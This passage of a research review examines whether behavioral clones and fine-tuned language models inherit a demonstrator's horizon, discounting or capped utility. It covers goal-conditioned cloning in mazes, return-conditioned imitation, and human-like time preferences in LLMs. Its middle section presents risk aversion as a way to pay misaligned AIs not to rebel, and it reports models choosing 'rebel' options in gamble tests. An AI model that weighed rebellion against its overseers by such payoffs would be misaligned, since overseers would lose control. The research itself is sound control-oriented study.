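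The same thing happened with a real robot arm in a kitchen, where people had demonstrated moving bread from the table to the oven and from a covered bowl to a serving plate. The clone succeeded in 60 percent of attempts at the first task and 50 percent at the second. When the researchers swapped the destinations, it failed all 40 attempts. They then trained another clone to choose at random between continuations where the recorded paths met, and used its successful runs as new demonstrations. A goal-conditioned clone trained on those runs succeeded in 80 and 50 percent of attempts at the two swapped tasks.

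### When success nearby carries over to distant goals

Myers and colleagues give a condition under which a policy that reaches all nearby goals will also reach distant ones. They call a policy planning-invariant if it takes the same action when aimed at a distant goal as when aimed at a waypoint on the way there:

π(a|s, g) = π(a|s, w),

where w is the waypoint that a planner picks between s and g. In the corridor, a planning-invariant policy that steps right from cell 1 toward cell 5 also steps right when the goal is cell 9.

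The theorem concerns policies that always take the action with the shortest estimated remaining distance to the goal. The estimates must satisfy the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), so a detour through w is never shorter than the direct distance. If such a policy is optimal for every pair of states less than some distance c apart, it is optimal for every pair. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance, starting with a goal nearly 2c away, which has a waypoint less than c away that the policy already heads for optimally. The same argument then covers goals up to 4c away, 8c away and so on.

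The theorem assumes perfect short trips everywhere, including near the distant goal. In practice, the success rate falls each time the distance doubles, and Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction that remains. With η = 0.8, a policy that always succeeds at 5 meters succeeds 51 percent of the time at 40 meters. With η = 0.5, it succeeds 12.5 percent of the time.

In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a method that builds in the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for several that measure straight-line distance between learned representations. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 meters away. Some methods kept part of their success on farther goals, but none generalized perfectly. All of these policies came from reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how well a cloned policy would reach farther goals.

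Planning invariance bears directly on Krueger's worry because a demonstrator with a limited horizon doesn't have it. A demonstrator that looks six steps ahead leaves cell 1 for a reward in cell 5 but has no reason to set off for the same reward in cell 9. A planning-invariant policy that sets off for cell 5 also sets off for cell 9. Building planning invariance into a clone could therefore prevent it from reproducing its demonstrator's horizon.

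### How far clones get

*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) tests clones in mazes where each training path spans at most four cells and the test goals are farther away. It compares plain goal-conditioned cloning with a version that also learns to predict a representation of a later state in the same recording. The added prediction gives places along a route similar representations, so the clone tends to treat a distant goal like a nearer point on the route to it.

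| Simulated robot and maze | Plain cloning | With predicted representations |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 45% | 58% |
| Four-legged, large | 3% | 19% |
| Humanoid, medium | 29% | 51% |
| Humanoid, large | 6% | 13% |

Across all eight tasks in the study, including some with camera images, average success rose from 26 to 35 percent. Predicting only the next state produced almost none of this improvement.

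The researchers also placed goals at increasing distances along each route. Every method's success rate dropped once the goal was more than four cells away, but it dropped most slowly with the predicted representations. In a giant maze, where the longest trips require joining about eight demonstrations, every method's success rate fell to zero for the most distant goals.

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results by changing the goals used in training. A geometric horizon model generates states that could follow a given state and action, with nearer states more likely than distant ones. It learns partly from its own predictions. In the corridor, it learns that cell 5 can follow cell 1 and that cell 9 can follow cell 5, so it can generate cell 9 as a possible future of cell 1. Training then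 pairs the recorded step right from cell 1 with cell 9 as the goal. Half of the training goals came from the model and half from the recordings.

The researchers tested this with a simulated point moving through mazes, again with training paths of at most four cells. For comparison, they trained another model to generate goals using only futures within single recordings. The last column gives results for an existing reinforcement learning method based on the triangle inequality.

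| Maze | Plain cloning | Generated goals, single recordings | Generated goals, joined recordings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55% | 70% | 99% | 88% |
| Large | 26% | 28% | 97% | 89% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| With random teleports | 44% | 48% | 66% | 2% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 79% | 58% |

So the improvement came mainly from joining recordings. In mazes seen through a camera, the method raised average success from 29 to 56 percent, but a plain clone with a different architecture reached 45 percent.

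The method also helped with moving blocks and pressing buttons, where each recording showed one action but the tests required several in a row. Average success rose from 13 percent with plain cloning to 52 percent. Plain clones trained on longer recordings, which included several actions, reached 44 percent on the same tests. How far a plain clone can get therefore depends heavily on where the recordings start and stop, which may be unrelated to how far ahead the demonstrator planned.

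The researchers also set the model's γ to 0.998, an effective horizon of 500 steps, without estimating the demonstrators' patience. Lawson and colleagues prove that if every goal came from a perfect model of this kind, training would amount to one step of reinforcement learning that improves on the demonstrators' average behavior. Their results therefore show what cloning can do with help from reinforcement learning, without which it scored zero in the giant maze.

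Larger networks might close some of the gap. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to move boxes between adjacent quarters of a grid, then tested them on diagonal moves. Enlarging the network improved stitching more than switching to a learning rule designed to pass information between separate experiences, but performance fell quickly with more boxes. These agents learned by reinforcement, so it's unclear whether size helps clones as much.

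### Asking for a score that no demonstrator reached

A user can also give a clone a target score, a method called return-conditioned imitation. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), the model receives the return-to-go, which in training is the sum of the rewards in the rest of the recording. When the model acts, the user enters a desired total instead, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

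Results vary when a cloned policy is asked for a higher score than any in its training data. *Decision Transformer* reports that its model could sometimes beat the highest score in its data for the Atari game Seaquest. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated walker whose performance held up when it was asked for very high scores, provided the training data were good. When most scores in the data were low, its performance fell quickly as the requested score rose.

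This variation is unsurprising because the training objective doesn't constrain what the model does with such requests, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a two-step example where a score of 2 is possible but both recordings scored 1, each with a different first move. If the model treats a request for 2 like a request for 1, the nearest it has seen, it picks between the two first moves at random.

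The requested score may also have little effect on the model's behavior. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that several such models behaved almost the same way when given different target scores in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. *Decision Transformer* had reported an almost perfect match between requested and achieved scores on the same task. The two studies may have tested different ranges of requested scores.

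Adding an estimate of each action's long-term value makes the response to a very high requested score more predictable. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, removed the highest-scoring recordings from two datasets, then requested scores near and above the remaining maximum. Their program generates several candidate actions and takes the one whose estimated value is closest to the request. It followed the requests more closely than Decision Transformer did. If the request exceeds every candidate's estimated value, the program takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. Yang and Zhang prove a similar result for their method as the request grows without limit.

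Asking a clone for a high score can also make it take more risk. Suppose a safe action always scores 60, while a gamble scores 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Every recording that scored 100 contains the gamble, so a clone asked to score 100 always gambles and averages 10.

None of this shows whether a clone has copied a utility cap. If no recording scores above 100, the demonstrator may have been unable to do better or may not have cared about scoring more, and the recordings can look the same either way. Asking the clone for 200 tests whether it has the skill to score higher, but a clone that succeeds may still have no tendency to exceed 100 when nobody asks it to. If the clone stops at 100, it may lack the skill.

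### Reaching far and caring about what is far

Goal-conditioned experiments have the same limitation. They measure whether a clone can reach a distant outcome chosen by a user, whereas a planning horizon or discount factor describes how much weight the demonstrator gives such an outcome when choosing for itself.

The training method even removes some of the evidence about this weight. If the demonstrator walks to a coin in cell 5, the program also uses the recording as an example of how to reach cells 2, 3 and 4, which the demonstrator was only passing through. The clone learns how to reach places but gets little information about which ones the demonstrator cared about.

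So a clone that gets lost on the way to a distant goal hasn't necessarily inherited a short horizon. If the recordings were short, it would probably get lost even if its demonstrator had planned without any limit. Reaching the far side of the giant maze doesn't show that a clone has dropped its demonstrator's limit either, because it was instructed to go there. How far a clone can get still matters for safety, since a clone that gives weight to distant outcomes can do little to bring them about if it can't reach them.

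To test how much weight a clone gives to distant rewards, an experimenter would have to confirm that it can reach every option and then let it choose the goal. Suppose the demonstrator is a program that can see all the rewards in a corridor and looks six steps ahead without discounting. It goes to any destination the experimenter names, however far away, and chooses its own when the destination is left blank. A clone trained on both kinds of recording would learn to make long trips and would also have examples of the demonstrator's own choices.

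The experimenter could then leave the destination blank and place a 1-point reward two cells to the left and a 5-point reward eight cells to the right. The demonstrator would go left because the larger reward is beyond its horizon. If the clone goes left with the destination blank but reaches the right-hand cell when instructed to, it has reproduced the demonstrator's choice. If it goes right with the destination blank, it has given weight to a reward that the demonstrator ignored.

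If the demonstrator always went to the nearest reward in the training data, the clone could learn that rule and go left without having learned a horizon or discounting. Some recordings should therefore show the demonstrator passing up a small reward nearby for a larger one five or six steps away. As with the gem puzzles, one clone could train only on free choices where the horizon never affects the choice, and another on a mixture. Raising the distant reward from 5 points to 500 would help distinguish a horizon from discounting, since a horizon rules out any reward beyond it, however large.

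## Language models fine-tuned on the choices of an agent with capped utility

Experiments with language models come closer to testing whether a clone keeps its demonstrator's limit, in this case a utility cap. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on a capped-utility agent's choices about small gambles, then offered the models prizes many orders of magnitude larger.

These researchers want the models to keep the demonstrator's capped utility. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for AIs that value each additional unit of resources less than the last. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, it would still tend to prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion, so people could often pay it not to rebel. But developers can only afford to train with small amounts, so the plan fails if the model is cautious about small gambles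 but reckless about enormous ones.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

The agent in these experiments has the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−αx),

where x is a change in its money and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. Utility rises with x but never reaches 0, so the cap is gradual. With α = 0.01 per dollar, this is the curve from the earlier example of a gradual cap, shifted and rescaled in a way that changes no choices.

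A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values equally:

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)].

For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the expected value of e^(−αX) is 0.5e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, which gives a certainty equivalent of about $38. The agent therefore takes the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. As the prize grows, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of winning rises toward −100 ln 0.5 = $69.31 but never exceeds it. For a 10 percent chance, the limit is $10.54.

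Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion because the agent's wealth doesn't affect its choices. Adding a sum w to every outcome multiplies every utility by e^(−αw), which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that this makes the agent's choices easy to reward accurately, since a developer doesn't need to know what else the agent owns or expects to receive.

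Choices among prizes of $100 or less can't show that an agent's utility is capped at $100. An agent whose utility kept rising in a straight line above $100, at the slope it has just below $100, would make the same choices. But if offered either a sure $100 or an even chance of $10,000, the capped agent would take the $100 and the other would gamble.

### Training on $100, testing on astronomical prizes

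Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to choose between gambles as an agent with α = 0.01 would. No prize in training exceeded $100. They then tested the model at medium stakes (prizes up to $1 million), high stakes (up to $10 million) and astronomical stakes, where they explained in the prompt that huge dollar figures stood for correspondingly huge quantities of resources.

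In each test, "cooperate" means the capped agent's choice, and "rebel" means an option with a higher expected payoff that the agent would reject. The prompts present only gambles.

The researchers compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning is behavioral cloning applied to text. The model learned to reproduce 1,000 worked answers.
- Tie training is the same, except that in 300 of the 1,000 questions two or three options are exactly tied for best. A tie can reveal more about α than an ordinary choice, which only shows that α lies on one side of some value.
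- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers. In each of 600 pairs, the preferred answer came from the capped agent and the rejected one from an agent with linear utility.
- Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), who also trained models toward chosen utility functions, give the DPO loss in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, it is

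−log σ(β[log p(y) − log p(y′) − log p₀(y) + log p₀(y′)]),

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the model favors y over y′ more strongly than the original did. DPO therefore shows the model what an agent without the cap would do and trains it away from that, while cloning only shows it what the capped agent does.

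Before training, Qwen3-8B cooperated in about 2 percent of astronomical-stakes situations. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) likewise found this model close to risk-neutral at every stake. The rate rose to about 70 percent with supervised fine-tuning or tie training, but only to 52 percent with DPO and 39 percent with steering. A workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly lower rates of 65 percent for supervised fine-tuning, 67 percent for tie training and 46 percent for DPO, and reports that steering performed poorly on Qwen. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, a Gemma model and a Llama model.

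The rise from 2 to 70 percent is large, and the prizes were up to 98 orders of magnitude bigger than those in training. The 52 percent cooperation rate is harder to interpret, because a model that picked at random between two options would cooperate half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6 percent of pairs. Recognizing the right reasoning is easier than producing it, so a model may not act on that reasoning as reliably.

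### What the models had to copy

Each demonstration here contains a situation and an action, like an ordinary recording, but also a calculation of the expected utilities with α = 0.01 before the option is named. Nothing in these calculations suggests that utility becomes linear above $100. A model that has learned to write −e^(−0.01x) can apply it to a prize of any size, and if it does so correctly, it will always cooperate.

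The experiment therefore tests whether a model extends a written formula to much larger numbers. This should be easier than inferring a cap from choices alone, yet the best models still rebelled in about 30 percent of situations with astronomical stakes.

Some of the test situations also reveal little about whether an agent's utility is capped. In one medium-stakes example, the model has $70,000 in the bank and chooses between two gambles. The first has an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14 percent chance of losing the $70,000. The second has a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22 percent chance of losing the $70,000. For the capped agent, losing $70,000 has a utility of −e^700, a number with more than 300 digits, so it takes the gamble less likely to lose the money, which is the first. An agent that valued losses the same way but had no cap on gains would make the same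 choice.

An example without losses is more informative. The first option gives $749 with probability 0.82 and otherwise nothing. The second gives either $1,810 or $2,430 with a combined probability of 0.80, $10.50 with probability 0.06 and nothing with probability 0.14. The second option has an expected value of $1,670, compared with $614 for the first. The capped agent still prefers the first option, because its certainty equivalent is $171, compared with $164 for the second. To this agent, $2,430 is hardly better than $749, so it cares mainly about avoiding an outcome near zero. The agent whose utility is linear above $100 would take the second option. Scoring situations without losses separately would therefore give better evidence that a model has learned the cap.

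### Results by level of stakes

Dhoot and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning, tie training and DPO on four newer models, using the same data. They trained each model once with each method and tested it on 200 situations at each level of stakes. Each cell below gives the percentage of cooperate choices at medium, high and astronomical stakes, in that order.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO |
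|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45, 48, 41 | 71, 67, 69 | 54, 55, 46 | 50, 51, 41 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30, 21, 6 | 25, 21, 12 | 20, 17, 12 | 45, 47, 39 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18, 7, 4 | 65, 68, 63 | 62, 59, 58 | 18, 8, 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25, 14, 3 | 59, 50, 34 | 90, 89, 87 | 21, 15, 4 |

Tie training on Gemma-4-31B comes closest to a model that has inherited the cap. Before training, this model cooperated less as the stakes rose, but afterward its rate stayed close to 90 percent at every level. Ordinary demonstrations had a weaker effect on the same model, and its rate fell from 59 to 34 percent as the stakes rose. Neither kind of demonstration did much for Qwen3.8-27B, the only model on which DPO worked best. With a single run per method, it's unclear how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from chance in training. (The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B also gave an unreadable answer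 more than 5 percent of the time, and its rates leave those answers out.)

A model could score well on these tests by always choosing the most cautious option. The benchmark checks for this with situations where an agent with α = 0.10, which is far too cautious, would choose differently from one with α = 0.01. After supervised fine-tuning or tie training, both Gemma models chose correctly in at least 96 percent of these situations, up from about 80 percent, so they had learned something about how cautious to be.

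Dhoot and colleagues also tested gambles over GPU-hours, lives saved and a user's money, at mixed stakes. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma-4-12B chose the capped agent's option more often, rising from 19 to 74 percent of the time for GPU-hours, from 16 to 52 percent for lives saved and from 23 to 73 percent for the user's money. The demonstrations involved only the agent's own money, and someone who caps how much they value their own money may not cap how much they value saving lives. A clone can therefore apply a cap to decisions where its demonstrator wouldn't have.

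### Changing the format

The same researchers then tested whether the models would choose as the capped agent does when the question took a different form. They placed the decision inside a larger task, had the models act through a software tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the models to divide a budget instead of picking an option.

They compared the models trained on choices with models trained by their own method, character training. Character training starts with a written description of a risk-averse character, including the formula for its utility. A copy of the model with this description in its prompt serves as the demonstrator. The model in training answers open-ended questions without seeing the description, and training moves its word probabilities toward the demonstrator's. One of the 960 questions is whether to leave a stable job for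 one that pays 20 percent more but is less secure. None includes a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

The table gives the average percentage of answers that matched the capped agent's across the four changed formats.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55 | 55 | 57 | 52 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 46 | 50 | 49 | 95 |
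| Gemma-4-12B | 47 | 85 | 83 | 46 | 77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 63 | 83 | 51 | 75 |

On Qwen, character training did much better than any training on choices. On Gemma, tie training beat character training on both models, and supervised fine-tuning beat it on the smaller one. The comparison somewhat favors character training, because Dhoot and colleagues used the best of twelve character descriptions for each model but only one run of each other method. But they chose each description by its score on the original menus, before running these tests.

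The models failed most clearly on the budget questions. Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 can stake any part of its budget on an even chance of gaining twice the stake or losing it. Its best stake is (ln 2)/0.03 = $23.10, whether the budget is $100 or $1 million. An agent with linear utility would stake everything. In the actual questions, the capped agent's best stake was typically 13 percent of the budget. After supervised fine-tuning, the two Qwen models gave answers closest to staking everything in 98 and 94 percent of cases. Before training, the figures were 86 and 80 percent, so the demonstrations did not correct this tendency and may have strengthened it.

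The training format may explain much of this. In the Qwen models' training data, the worked calculations were in the hidden reasoning channel, which Dhoot and colleagues turned off during testing. On the budget questions, the fine-tuned Qwen models typically answered in nine tokens, too few for a calculation. The character-trained Qwen models typically wrote between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and did much better.

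On the original menus, where the prompt told models to return only an option's label, the same character-trained Qwen models cooperated just 54 and 39 percent of the time. They may have learned to do a calculation when they could write more than a label, without acquiring a preference that also guides their quick answers.

Character training also went wrong on Gemma-4-31B. The model cooperated in 91 percent of the original situations and always answered correctly in three of the changed formats. But it staked nothing on any budget question and refused every gamble in a separate test where the capped agent would have accepted. It answered without calculating in these formats and seems to have learned to avoid gambles in general.

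Leaving the description in the prompt worked well on the original menus, where all four models cooperated 83 to 89 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompting did not change their models' risk preferences, though further training did. The results may differ because the descriptions used by Dhoot and colleagues included detailed instructions for calculating utility.

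### A cap can look like impatience

Character training also had a side effect: averaged over the twelve descriptions, the preference for immediate rewards rose in all four models. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) explains that the test Dhoot and colleagues used measures whether a model prefers a smaller immediate reward to a larger delayed one.

| Model | Before training | Character training | Unrelated character |
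|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

The last column shows results for a character who looks after a small town's mineral collection and has no stated attitude to risk. About half of the rise on Qwen also occurred with this character, so that half may come from the training method itself. On Gemma, nearly all of the rise seems to come from the description of risk aversion. Models trained on choices showed no consistent rise, but after supervised fine-tuning or tie training, the two Gemma models gave too few readable answers to tell.

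The rise doesn't necessarily mean the models began to discount the future more. Suppose the capped agent can take $500 now or $1,000 in a year. If we add 1 to its utility so that getting nothing is worth 0, the $500 is worth 0.9933 and the $1,000 is worth 0.99995. The agent takes the $500 if its γ per year is below about 0.993, whereas an agent with linear utility would take it only if γ were below 0.5. An observer who didn't know about the cap could therefore mistake a very patient agent for an impatient one.

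Smaller rewards would help separate the two explanations. The capped agent takes $5 now over $10 in a year only if γ is below 0.51, almost the same threshold as for an agent with linear utility. If character-trained models still preferred the immediate reward at that size, a cap could not explain the preference. The models might also prefer immediate rewards because they are risk-averse and regard delayed rewards as less certain.

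### Asking a model what it learned

A fine-tuned model can sometimes describe the preferences it has learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work from 2025 in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking decisions. When asked about their attitude to lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) extends this to numerical weights. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models could then report those weights without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense.

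These results suggest that querying a clone might sometimes give an estimate of the demonstrator's parameters. A model trained on the choices of a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 might output a number near 0.9. If a limit never affected the demonstrations, the model could at best output the value it happened to learn, which may differ from the demonstrator's.

### Fine-tuning on a known discount rate

We found no published experiment that fine-tunes a language model on choices made with a known discount factor and then tests the model at longer delays. Two related studies use methods that could be part of such an experiment.

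*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) derives a steering vector from short-term and long-term answers, then applies it while the model chooses between a sum now and a larger one later. The choices cover 12 delays and 8 ratios between the sums, with each ratio repeated at 8 scales. Varying the scale while holding the ratio fixed could help distinguish discounting from a cap on utility. But the steering vector doesn't come from a demonstrator with a known discount factor γ, so there is no correct answer to compare with the model's choices.

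The questions in *EconEvals* (2025) have correct answers because the prompts state the annual interest rate a user wants the model to apply. The model chooses between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. This tests whether a model can follow a stated rate, not whether it can learn one from examples.

An experimenter could fine-tune a model on the same questions with delays of up to a year, without stating the discount rate or showing any calculations, and then test it with delays of five years. Suppose the demonstrator discounts at a continuously compounded rate of 10 percent per year (γ = 0.905). The table compares the smallest sums it would wait for with those of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per year.

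| Delay | Constant rate | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.84 | $100.83 |
| 6 months | $105.13 | $105.00 |
| 1 year | $110.52 | $110.00 |
| 5 years | $164.87 | $150.00 |

If the offers are in whole dollars, no choice at delays of up to a year clearly distinguishes the demonstrator from the hyperbolic discounter. An offer of $155 in five years does, because the demonstrator refuses it and the discounter accepts it. The clone's answer to that offer would show which way it had extended the pattern.

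The same design could test Krueger's worry directly. Suppose the demonstrator also ignores everything more than two years away. This horizon doesn't change any choice in the training data, but it makes the demonstrator refuse even $1,000 in five years. A clone that accepts the $1,000 has learned to discount without learning the horizon.

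## Time and risk preferences that language models took from human text

Pretraining a language model is behavioral cloning on a very large scale. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, most of it written by people, by minimizing the same log loss used in ordinary behavioral cloning. Psychologists and economists have used questions to measure how steeply people discount the future, so researchers can ask models the same questions and compare their answers with people's.

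The comparison is only indirect evidence about cloning, partly because researchers usually test models after further training, which can change their preferences. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compared a base model with versions fine-tuned toward ethical values. The base model put the most money into risky assets, and the most strongly tuned version put in the least, even when the prompt told it to be risk-loving.

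Human text also contains more descriptions of choices than actual choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to answer as someone dependent on heroin. In the human data they cite, heroin patients discount about twice as steeply as other people. But when the model reasoned before answering, it chose the later payment in 22 of 27 questions, often because waiting would help with recovery. It may have learned this from advice about addiction rather than from records of what addicted people choose.

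The writers also differ from one another, so there is no single human discount rate for a model to copy.

### Estimating a discount rate

A hyperbolic discounter who is indifferent between S now and L after D days has S = L/(1 + kD), and therefore

k = (L/S − 1)/D.

A higher k means less patience, and each choice puts a bound on k. Taking $31 now over $85 in 7 days implies a k above 0.249 per day, and waiting implies a k below that value. The questionnaire that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used has 27 such choices, and the estimate is the k consistent with the most answers.

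The estimated discount rate, k, was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for a Claude model, a Gemini model and Qwen3-8B. Earlier research found a k of about 0.013 for people without an addiction. At 0.013, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 now, while at 0.0016 it is worth $95. The models therefore look several times more patient than people.

A second method gave the opposite result for the same Qwen models. For each question, the researchers varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's choice flipped. Qwen3-4B's choice flipped on 26 of 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018. Qwen3-8B's flipped on only 8, with a median of 0.057. Both medians are above the human rate and exclude questions where the choice never flipped. On one of those questions, Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answered, chose $31 now over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7.

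The search assumes that each question has one switching point, which the models may not have. In one case, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $47 immediately over $924 later, and took it. When the later amount was $925, it gave almost the same argument but chose to wait. The rates below 0.005 therefore summarize answers to one questionnaire and are weak evidence of a stable preference.

### More or less patient than people

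Earlier studies found that models were less patient than people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between a payment in one month and a larger one up to three years later. GPT-3.5's choices did not depend on the interest rate. GPT-4's did, but its estimated discount rate was above 100 percent a year in all 22 languages tested, while the human studies they cite found rates below 100 percent. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models, and the three that passed a basic consistency check all discounted more steeply than people.

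*EconEvals*, a 2025 study, found much lower rates. When 16 models chose for a user without being told an interest rate, the rates that best fit their choices ranged from 3.8 to 11.4 percent a year.

These studies use different formulas and units, so the table converts their estimates into the amount that would be worth as much as $100 received six months earlier.

| Study | Who chose | Equivalent sum |
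|---|---|---|
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Qwen3-8B, Claude, Gemini | $129 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Qwen3-4B | $146 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | People | $337 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, search for the flip | Qwen3-4B | $429 |
| Goli and Singh, in dollars | GPT-4 | $148 |
| Goli and Singh, in dollars | People, in an earlier study | $102 to $114 |
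| *EconEvals* | 16 models | $102 to $106 |

GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B require almost the same compensation for waiting, $148 and $146. One paper describes its model as less patient than people and the other describes its model as more patient, mainly because their human benchmarks are so far apart. Part of the gap between the benchmarks may come from the size of the payments. The questionnaire uses sums mostly under $100, and *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

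The timing of the first payment matters too. Goli and Singh set it a month away so that present bias would not raise the estimate, whereas the other studies in the table offered it immediately.

The low rates in *EconEvals* may partly reflect its design. It considered only rates up to 20 percent a year, so it could not have found a rate as high as GPT-4's. It also asked the models to decide for a user and explain their reasoning, which may have led them to give standard financial advice. The results were at least stable, since giving the user one of 36 names had no significant effect and differences between models accounted for 98 percent of the variation.

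Asking a language model to explain its choice before making it can make the model more or less patient. In Goli and Singh's study, explaining first raised GPT-4's rate of choosing the later payment from 16 to 34.5 percent. In the search by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, explaining first made Qwen3-4B much more likely to insist on immediate money. GPT-4's explanations mentioned risk more often as the delay grew, so some of its apparent impatience may be doubt that the later payment would arrive.

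### The shape of the discount curve

A model could be more or less patient than people and still have learned the human pattern, in which impatience declines with delay. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested for this pattern by offering models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the multiple M at which the model was indifferent. A later dollar is then worth 1/M of an immediate one, and plotting 1/M against delay gives the discount curve.

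A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discount curve closely, and an exponential fitted it poorly. As model scale increased, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse. This is some of the best evidence that models acquire human-like discounting, although the researchers excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

The hyperbolic shape of larger models' discounting doesn't by itself support the inference that they place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential at long delays, but it still gives distant payments little weight if the discount rate k is high. With k = 0.013 per day, a payment five years away is worth 4 percent of the same payment today.

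A hyperbolic curve also need not mean that the writers discounted hyperbolically. Suppose each writer discounts at a constant rate r, so that a payment at time t has weight e^(−rt), and the rates vary between writers. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight is

∫ (1/k)e^(−r/k) e^(−rt) dr = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running over all positive r. A model that valued payments at the writers' average would therefore discount hyperbolically even though none of them did. But a model that reproduced how often the writers wait would be indifferent where half of them wait. That point depends on the median writer, whose curve is exponential. So whether a mixture of writers can explain GPT-4o's hyperbola depends on how the model combines them.

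Many language models may not have a discount curve to fit. If a model discounts future payments, its chance of choosing the later payment should rise with the premium for waiting and fall with the delay. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no such pattern in most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering. A program can still fit a discount rate to these models' answers, but the rate predicts little about their choices.

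Mazyaki and colleagues found similar problems in several of the 12 models they tested. Some gave the same answer in every trial, while others gave scattered answers. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their choices almost as much as the test allowed when prompted to be future-oriented or present-oriented. GPT-4o became less patient when prompted to be future-oriented.

### Choosing under a stated deadline

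A deadline gives a clearer test because it makes some choices plainly wrong. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, and stated the time horizon that mattered for the decision. When that horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time.

| Horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
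|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows how often each model chose the ten-year payment. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose it in about half the cases where it would arrive too late, because the model usually picked whichever option came first in the prompt. Swapping the order left its choice unchanged in at most 6 percent of cases. Several frontier models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT models, chose the payment that would arrive in time in 95 to 100 percent of cases.

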